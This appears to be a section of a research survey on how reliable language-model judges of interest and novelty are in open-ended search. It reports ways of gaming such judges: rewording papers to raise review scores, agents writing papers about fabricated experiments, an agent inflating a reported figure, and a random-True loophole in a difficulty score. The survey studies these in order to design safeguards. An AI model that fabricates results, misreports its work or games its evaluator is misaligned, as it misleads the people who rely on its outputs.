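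Another experiment used GPT-4 to write poems, rate them from 1 to 10 and sort them into five genres and five tones. The search reached a total of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem never varied by more than a point, but consistent ratings can still be wrong, and people rated only the opinions and stories. When the system told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for, the search did about as well as asking for poems in randomly chosen genres and tones. Much of the gain over unguided poems may therefore have come from asking for variety.

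Correct labels can also produce poor results. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which most writers would care about. A more accurate judge would not have fixed this, because the chosen axis left out part of what makes such a story good.

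## How far model judgements of interest and novelty match people's

The people who rated stories for Bradley and colleagues mostly shared the model's preferences, but almost any reader can judge a short story. Judging whether a research idea is new or a problem is worth solving takes more knowledge. If a model is bad at this to begin with, a search can fill its archive with dull or familiar items without gaming the model.

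Few studies directly test judgments of interest, and the most detailed one covers math problems. More studies test judgments of novelty, usually of research ideas. The largest group tests how models review whole papers, which also involves judging soundness and clarity. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another, since a paper can be sound but dull, or present a new idea that is pointless.

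### Interest in math problems and games

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how 12 language models and 63 people rated 18 problems, mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. The people were recruited online and had studied some college mathematics. Each person spent at least a minute on each of ten problems, then rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. The models rated the same problems many times.

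The researchers averaged the ratings for each problem and calculated R², the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the model. When they split the people into two random groups, R² between the groups was 0.72. The best models therefore predicted people's average interest about as well as another group of people did. But the comparison used only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", was an attention check. If the calculation included that problem, it would have raised the agreement without testing much judgment.

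The models' ratings of interest also followed their ratings of difficulty more closely than people's did. The average R² between the two ratings was 0.47 within one person's ratings and about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering). Some of this gap probably comes from noise, which averaging removes from the models' ratings but not from one person's. Even so, a search that relied on such a judge might be able to make any problem rate as "interesting" by making it harder.

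Model judges agreed only weakly with people about problems that models wrote, which is the case that matters most for open-ended search. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 competition problems, threw out the invalid ones, and collected 360 ratings from 30 new participants, who didn't know where the problems came from. The participants found many of the problems interesting, but the best model judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with theirs (R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. Models that had matched people well on human-written problems did no better here than the others.

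The sample was small, and the remaining problems may have been more alike, which would lower any correlation. Still, the judge in an open-ended search rates generated items, and good agreement with people on human-written items did not predict how well a judge would do on generated ones.

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares how much fun people and models expected 121 games to be. Agreement with people varied widely between models, and among OpenAI's models it did not rise steadily as they became more advanced. People also split into two groups over some of the games.

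### Ideas that looked newer than they were

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested what those ratings were worth. It randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 expert researchers, who carried them out, and reviewers then scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how far the scores moved between the proposal and the finished project:

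| Measure | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers expected the model's to be more effective than the experts', scoring them 6.00 and 4.83 respectively. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.

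These results show that a written proposal is poor evidence of how good an idea is, and that proposals from language models are especially likely to look better than they are. A model judge that agreed perfectly with the human reviewers would have preferred the same disappointing ideas. Because all the reviewers were human, the results are not evidence that models are worse judges.

Reviewers may also miss that an idea is copied. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for similar existing work rather than judge how novel the documents seemed. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an earlier method step by step or borrowed significantly from existing work. None of the copied documents credited its source, and all had passed the generating systems' own plagiarism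 checks. In separate experiments, automated detectors were also poor at catching deliberately copied ideas in model-written text.

Passing a copied document as new is a more serious failure for a novelty judge than disagreeing with people about taste, because a document copied from a published paper isn't new by anyone's standard. It may also look better than an original idea, since it describes a method that already works. The AI Scientist's novelty check also passed familiar techniques, and in both cases the judge failed to find the earlier work.

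### Models as judges of novelty

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared model judges with experts on research questions presented without proposed methods. They had a model reconstruct the question behind each of a set of recent computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work each paper drew on and wrote five questions of their own. Two model judges then scored every question on originality, how well it addressed a gap in the literature, and how non-obvious it was.

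The language-model judges rated the generated questions as highly novel. When they saw all the questions for a paper together, they preferred the generated ones even more strongly. Experts instead preferred the questions that the papers' authors had pursued.

The scoring gave the generated questions an advantage by comparing the best of five with a single question from the authors. A model had worded the authors' questions too, so the judges weren't just choosing machine prose over human prose. The experts found many of the generated questions too narrow or too closely tied to one earlier paper. When the researchers asked the judges specifically about narrowness, the results came closer to the experts' views. The judges could detect the fault, but their novelty ratings didn't reflect it.

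In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on clearer cases, which they chose by searching the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions for comments on originality. The novel ideas came from accepted papers with top ratings whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The unoriginal ideas came from rejected papers with the lowest ratings, whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. In a second test, they replaced the unoriginal papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, given only the name of a research area.

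The table shows how well each judge sorted single ideas into novel and not novel. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to both groups. A perfect judge scores 100 and random guessing scores about 50.

| Judge | Human ideas only | Novel human ideas and generated ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
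| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 |

All the judges did better than chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 did well. But these ideas came from the two extremes, and most of what a search produces is likely to fall in between.

The verdicts also depended heavily on the prompt, as they had when researchers reworded the one for Motif. Removing a warning against trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's score on human ideas by 10 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 7. When judges chose the more novel of two ideas, telling them that reviewers had found one novel and the other not could reverse more than half of a judge's verdicts and change its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. These choices were least stable when one of the ideas was generated. Giving the judges related papers or more time to reason helped little overall.

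Sternlicht and colleagues had assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the human idea paired with it. To check, they asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. The professor chose the human idea every time. In 25 of these pairs, the model that was best at judging pairs had chosen the generated idea or failed to choose. One person's opinion on 30 pairs can't confirm the assumption for the whole set, but it suggests that the model was wrong where it disagreed with the assumption.

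Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected 1,381 research ideas that experts had scored from 1 to 5 for novelty. They found that models often reasoned much as the experts did but gave the wrong score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that six more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, avoided both ends of this scale. That would be a particular problem in open-ended search, which depends on noticing the rare idea that deserves a 5.

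### How presentation changes a model's review

The next studies concern the quality of papers, not how interesting they are. They are still relevant because they change how a paper presents its content and measure how the judge's verdict responds, which directly tests whether the judge has a weakness that a search could exploit.

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models from the period of GPT-4o score conference papers before and after small changes to the text that were meant to preserve its meaning. Between 71% and 92% of attempts raised the total score by at least one point, depending on the model and the type of change. The average rise was 2.4 to 4.7 points. The total is the sum of eight separate scores, so each rose by about 0.3 to 0.6 points on average. The researchers plotted the separate scores for only one model. Its originality score moved less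 than most of the others, which is mildly reassuring for the use of models to judge novelty.

For a typical paper, Lin and colleagues' program tried dozens of versions and kept the highest-scoring one, so it was already doing a short search against a judge. Some of the gain could be luck if the reviewer's scores for the same text vary between readings.

Newer reviewers respond similarly to a single rewrite. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that rewriting 60 ICLR 2026 papers raised their scores from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A few of the edits changed more than the presentation, so the figure may slightly overstate the effect of wording alone. An increase of this size could easily change the decision on a paper near the acceptance threshold, though not on a very weak one.

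*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) follows one paper through this process. The reviewer first listed six weaknesses, including that the paper tested its method on only two datasets. After a rewrite that left the data and results unchanged, the reviewer dropped three of the weaknesses and softened the other three. The reviewer now counted the choice of two datasets as a strength and scored the paper 6 out of 10, a weak acceptance. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

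Confident language has a similar effect. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes experiments that varied how authoritative a paper's wording sounded without changing the science, and model reviewers substantially preferred the confident versions. Outright exaggeration raises scores less reliably. According to *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026), earlier studies found that overclaiming lowered scores on average. But papers with low initial scores were more vulnerable to changes in wording, which is a problem for a search that produces mostly weak material.

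Manipulation affects some review systems less. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that manipulating 50 rejected papers had only mild effects on two existing systems, though for each system it reports this under only one of two scoring methods. The paper's own system had the smallest average change, but the changes varied widely from paper to paper.

Model reviewers can also accept papers with no real results. *BadScientist* (2025) describes an agent that wrote papers about experiments nobody had run. Model reviewers, with acceptance thresholds set to match ICLR 2025, accepted up to 82% of them under the most successful approach. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance. A person reading the review would see the warning, but a search that keeps papers by their scores would not use it.

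Sometimes a paper doesn't contain the evidence a reviewer needs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a model look for faults in automated research, such as choosing which experiments to report after seeing the test results. The model was right 51% of the time when it read only the resulting papers, about what guessing would achieve if half the cases were faulty, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

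### Two papers graded by researchers who knew the problem

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed human judges than most of these studies. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about language model personas and one about detecting changes in tabular data. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work and $3,000 for model use. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference submission.

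The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed problems with rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Both graders rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But each agent gave up its most ambitious aim within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. The agents misjudged their progress because they couldn't tell a dead end from a promising idea that needed a better experiment.

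Each agent could also send drafts to a model reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and flagged many of the faults that the experts later raised. But it listed the serious ones among minor complaints, and it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the experts thought were clearly below standard. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside review tool that had recommended accepting early drafts, although their other reviewers disagreed.

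Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the model reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. They found no significant reward hacking, so learning to please a judge was not why either agent's paper failed.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them and might also have preferred their own approach to the question. The team says that some of its core members doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design. In a repeat of the tabular data experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same weaknesses, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result.

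### People disagree too

It is unfair to expect a model to match people more closely than they match each other. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.41 between human reviewers and 0.42 between an automated reviewer and a human, so the automated reviewer agreed with a human about as closely as another human did.

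Interest probably varies even more, because it depends on what someone already knows. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024) had leaders of research groups rate how interesting they found suggested ideas. The prompts asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to predict which of two ideas would be rated higher included each researcher's background. A model asked only what "people" find interesting has to estimate the interest of some average person.

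Human disagreement explains only some of the poor results. Sternlicht and colleagues used only ideas whose reviewers had not taken opposite sides on originality, and the judges still made many mistakes. Human disagreement also cannot explain why one judge reverses its verdict on the same pair of ideas when the prompt changes, since at least one verdict must be wrong.

Human reviewers' tastes also vary, so their errors are less likely to steer a search in one direction than a single model's consistent bias is. Mishra and colleagues found that most models' ratings of a math problem did not reproduce the spread in people's ratings. A carefully chosen mix of four models came much closer, which suggests that combining different judges could recover some of the variety in human tastes.

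### Whether newer models judge better

Models that are newer or better at other tasks don't always judge novelty or interest better. In tests by Sternlicht and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 judged novelty far better than Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.1. Mishra and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small model, best matched the spread of human ratings of interest, while GPT-5 and o3, which are far stronger at mathematics, were among the worst. Many of these judges are already out of date, so their failures may be temporary.

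*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators in about 72% of cases about which of two proposals was more original. That is good enough to be useful, but the figure comes from only two annotators and 60 comparisons.

Training a judge for the task may help more than waiting for a better general model. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. With a program that looked up related papers, the model was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of the human experts they recruited, and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, including some that an AI agent had written. However, Wen and colleagues could check these predictions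 against benchmark results, which can't show which idea was more interesting.

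## Keeping a judge accurate under optimisation

Gaming requires a judge whose mistakes depend on what it reads, a generator that can produce text that triggers those mistakes, selection that makes such text more common, and nothing outside the loop to remove it. Preventing any one of these conditions would in principle prevent gaming. The available safeguards only weaken them, so a search probably needs several safeguards.

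### Giving the judge better evidence

Judges make some mistakes because they lack the information they need. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer reading only a paper's text could not detect fabrication even if all the ablation results were made up.

Luo and colleagues tested how much the code and experiment logs help, using research by AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They looked for four flaws:

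- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** choosing test datasets that make good results easy.
- **Data leakage:** letting the test data influence training.
- **Metric misuse:** reporting whichever measure of success looks best.
- **Post-hoc selection bias:** running many experiments and reporting those with the best test results.

For each flaw, they assembled 200 cases, half of them with the flaw, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the flaw was present. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the model flagged.

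| Flaw | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When given only the paper, the model flagged sound work almost as often as flawed work. Access to logs and code helped it most in detecting data leakage, probably because a paper can describe a proper split between training and test data that the code doesn't implement. But leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand, and inserted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Nobody had tried to hide the flaws from an auditor either.

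Acting on the remaining false alarms would remove a lot of sound work. Suppose a search produces 1,000 projects, 100 of them flawed. At these rates, the auditor would flag about 78 of the flawed projects and 270 of the sound ones. Discarding everything it flagged would reduce the flawed share from 10% to about 3%, but would also discard 30% of the sound work. That loss could be acceptable in a search with plenty of proposals, unless the auditor tended to flag the most unusual ones.

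Extra evidence can also mislead a judge. AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory both let the model that chooses between experiments see their test results, which researchers should normally hold back until the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed the test results so that the worst experiment appeared to be the best. AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst experiment before the change, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. The model that chooses between experiments shouldn't see test results, although an auditor of the finished work needs them.

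The evidence must also be easy to find. In a test in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), auditors running on GPT-5.6 Sol had the full record of work by another research agent, Kosmos. Kosmos's report had inflated a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the dataset summary gave only a reference to the file containing the true value. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives auditors a checklist that includes confirming that every function named in a report exists and comparing every reported value with the raw results. A program could do some of these checks without relying on a model's judgement.

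Some evidence suggests that models can do this kind of work well. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised AI reviewers for finding problems in the code, and one wrote that no other reviewer could have found a particular problem from the manuscript alone. These comments don't show how often the AI reviewers succeeded.

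It probably also helps if the auditor is not the model that did the work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that a separate auditing product caught 46.9 percentage points more of the faults in some scientific code than the model that wrote it did. The model that wrote the code also flagged 18% to 27% of the correct code. The product came with its own rulebook, so the choice of model may not explain the whole gap.

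### Retraining the judge as the search moves

Zhang and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a more general way to reduce a judge's errors, which they call Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. They modelled it on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of a system's outputs. OMNI's version would start with a language model that has already learned a lot about what people find interesting. People would evaluate the model's judgments, and the system would fine-tune it on their corrections "as often as necessary". This could correct poor judgments, teach the model about unfamiliar skills and adapt it to a particular field.

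The retraining has to be repeated because a search keeps producing new kinds of cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, notes that a reward model must stay reliable on the outputs optimization leads to, as well as on the examples people have already labeled. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when an unchanged judge agrees less with people as the cases change.

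The closest test of repeated retraining is by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. Their system learns what counts as different, not what counts as interesting. An evaluator sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. The system turns each solution into a short list of numbers, z, and adjusts how it does so to reduce the error

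error = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here the evaluator has chosen the second solution, D is the distance between two lists, and m is a margin. The error is zero when the third solution is at least m farther from the first than the second is. The numbers then serve as the axes of a MAP-Elites grid.

Ding and colleagues compared two ways of collecting the same number of judgments. One version collected them all on random solutions before the search began. The other collected a quarter at the start and another quarter after each of 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, each time using solutions from the current archive. The table shows how much of the space of possible positions each version reached, for a simulated robot arm and for a robot in a maze.

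| Diversity measure | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Learned once, before the search | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Relearned during the search | 77.3% | 51.3% |
| True positions | 79.5% | 52.7% |

Relearning the measure nearly closed the gap with a search that used the true positions. This is good evidence that judgments of random early solutions are a poor guide to later ones. The evidence that the updated measure was accurate is weaker, because these figures count every solution found during the search. In the maze, the final archive covered only 27.2% of positions, against 52.6% when the search used the true positions.

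In these two experiments, a program simulated human judgments from the true positions. When the researchers reversed up to 20% of the robot-arm judgments at random, the retrained version still did better than the other version did with perfect judgments. But random mistakes don't push a search in any particular direction, so the test provides little evidence about gaming.

In a third experiment, on generating images, the judgments came from DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 human comparisons. People who didn't know which method produced which images found the search's images more diverse 66.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% for images selected only for how well they matched the prompt. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method, which also produced solutions that were more diverse, by human preference, than those from methods that learned from the data alone.

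### Cost and delay

The robot-arm search evaluated 100,000 solutions using only 1,000 judgments. At a minute each, these would take a person about 17 hours. Comparing research projects takes far longer, so people could review only a small sample.

The reviews also have to come early. Suppose a misleading phrase appears in 1% of a search's new items, and this share doubles with every 1,000 proposals. After 1,000 proposals the phrase is in 2% of new items, and a random sample of 30 would miss it more than half the time. After 5,000 it is in 32%, and reviewers would easily notice it, but by then the archive already holds many examples. Reviewing the highest-scoring items instead might find the phrase sooner, since an exploit should be more common among them.

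Retraining the judge doesn't remove the items it has already accepted. Ding and colleagues dealt with this by restarting the search from its current solutions after each update, using the new measure. But they made their last update halfway through the search, because they expected the measure to become more reliable over time. That schedule can't be applied to an open-ended search, which has no halfway point, and a search that is learning to exploit its judge may need more frequent updates later on.

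*PromptOps* uses a separate component to decide when to update the judge's prompt, while others choose the update method, select human feedback and write the new prompt. The aim is to balance better agreement with people against the resources each update uses. Whatever the schedule, designers need to test an updated judge on human judgments held back from tuning, since the judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with people much less often outside its small tuning set. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy on held-back judgments closely tracked the success of the search, so it could show when a system needs more feedback.

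Leaving people out of the updates would be faster and cheaper. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes recent methods that update the reward model and the generator together, on the grounds that a fixed reward model makes hacking worse. But the two models could drift in the same direction. In Zhou's experiment, for instance, a model trained on its own verdicts accepted more and more of its own wrong answers.

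Herrmann and Schmidhuber make the more basic objection that a truly open-ended system can't rely on people to filter its material. They also call interestingness a moving target, because material stops being interesting to a learner once it has been learned. Human labels could therefore become outdated even if nothing had gamed the judge. Having people occasionally review a sample takes much less work than having them filter everything, but it still limits how fast a search can safely run.

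### Making mistakes harder to reach and less rewarding

Some safeguards restrict the generator instead of changing the judge. ACES describes each item in a separate step that doesn't mention the requested skills, which makes it harder for a false claim to reach the judge. Hiding a checker's code from the generator makes the checker's weaknesses harder to find.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that strong optimization against a reward model can raise its scores while people's real preference for the outputs falls. Some methods therefore weaken the selection. A common remedy in training is to penalize the model for moving too far from the original model. Another is to penalize outputs where the reward model is less trustworthy.

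Both penalties conflict with the purpose of open-ended search, because a judge is likely to be least reliable on things unlike anything it has seen, which are what such a search is meant to find. Comparing candidates in pairs, as Rainbow Teaming does, avoids this problem but does not remove a consistent bias in the judge.

A gentler option is to limit the influence of each accepted item. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this by reducing an agent's chance of being selected as a parent each time it produces a working child. If ACES used the same rule, a mislabelled puzzle alone in its cell would soon be chosen less often as an example, but the rule would also slow the spread of good ideas.

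### Difficulty measured by attempts

Correction can also come from a grounded measure, such as the one ACES uses for difficulty. Pourcel and colleagues had the model Llama 3 70B attempt each puzzle 50 times and calculated

difficulty = 100 × (1 − solve rate)

A puzzle solved on 5 of the 50 attempts has a solve rate of 0.1 and scores 90, while one solved every time scores 0. The system discards any puzzle that the model never solves, because it may be impossible.

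Pourcel and colleagues argue that this score is harder to hack than a model's judgement because it measures the intended property directly. But it takes much more compute. A run generated 6,400 candidate puzzles, so scoring them could take up to 320,000 solution attempts, whereas a judge could rate them in 6,400 calls.

The score's known loophole, which the researchers never saw the generator use, is a test program that returns "True" at random once in every 50 tries. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

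1 − (49/50)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The table shows what would happen to such a puzzle.

| Successful attempts out of 50 | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | discarded |
| 1 | 37% | scores 98 |
| 2 | 19% | scores 96 |
| 3 or more | 8% | scores 94 or less |

A meaningless puzzle would therefore have a better than even chance of scoring at least 96. ACES also prompts the generator with example puzzles and their scores, and sets a target score between 90 and 100, so such a puzzle could spread once it appeared. Running the test program again on a successful answer would reveal the problem, because the answer would fail the second time in 98% of cases. Testing the puzzle on other models wouldn't reveal it, because the puzzle would appear equally hard whichever model was tested.

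This loophole is easier to repair than a judge's bias, because anyone who reads the test program can see the fault and fix it with a simple rule.

### A measure the search never optimises

ACES's count of filled cells is only as reliable as its labels. When Pourcel and colleagues labeled 60 puzzles by hand, 71% of the labeler's tags matched theirs, and the labeler found 75% of the tags they had assigned. They therefore asked whether ACES might still be exploiting its labeler's errors despite the separate descriptions.

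To check whether the variety in the labels was real, they used embedding models, which convert each puzzle into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and measured the average distance between pairs of puzzles. ACES never used these distances to select anything, so it was not optimising for them. Its puzzles were more diverse than those of the competing methods by this measure too, which is good evidence that the variety in the labels was at least partly real.

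The measure of diversity has to be separate from the search, as results from a competing method show. That method used one of the two embedding models to select diverse puzzles. It scored well on that model's measure, but much of its advantage disappeared both on the other model's measure and in the count of skill combinations.

A held-out measure can give reason to doubt a judge without showing that it is wrong. In *QD-Rec*, a model can admit new entries to an archive by judging them novel. The archive grew throughout the runs, but the average distance between entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. *QD-Rec* attributes this to later entries being distinct but within the range the archive already covered. They might instead have been near-copies that the judge wrongly called novel.

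Average distance can't distinguish these explanations. If half the items in a large archive are at 0 on a scale and half are at 1, the average distance between two items is about 0.5. If the search replaces them with items spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average falls to about 0.33, although the archive now covers the whole scale. Someone would have to read a sample of the new entries to find out whether they were worth keeping.

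The measure also stops being independent if people use it to choose between versions of a system. Designers who repeatedly kept the version with the highest embedding diversity would be optimising for that measure by hand. They could avoid this by saving one measure, or one group of human raters, for the final comparison.

### The return of narrow formulas

Grounded measures could bring back the problem that language-model judges were meant to solve, which is that formulas can reward the wrong things. ACES's difficulty score, for instance, would favour a tedious puzzle with hundreds of arbitrary conditions over an elegant one that a model solves half the time. Pourcel and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles should make sense and be hard for good reasons, and that measuring this is still an open problem.

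Research on mathematical theorems supports part of this objection. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs whose contributors mark some theorems as main results. He tested how often different scores ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same field:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% |
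| Weighted combination of features | 78.3% |
| Language-model judge, reading the statement only | 75.9% |
| Combination of features and judge | 81.3% |

No single feature did as well as all of them combined, so a simple formula misses much of what mathematicians select. But the combined features matched the judge even when the judge was also given the proof, and adding the judge to the features improved the result further. Measurements can therefore be used alongside a judge to assess interest.

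These results come from theorems that people wrote without trying to raise the score. Gangloff found that the combination favored long proofs that drew on several fields. A generator rewarded for this might pad its proofs or bring in other fields unnecessarily, and the score would then be no harder to game than the old formulas.

The objection is strongest when a search tries to maximize a grounded measure, and weaker when the measure only excludes failures and a judge chooses among the rest. For example, a puzzle search could require that a model solve each puzzle at least once and fail at least once, but give no further credit for difficulty. This would do little to push the search toward puzzles with hundreds of arbitrary conditions, though a judge biased toward elaborate puzzles could still favor them.
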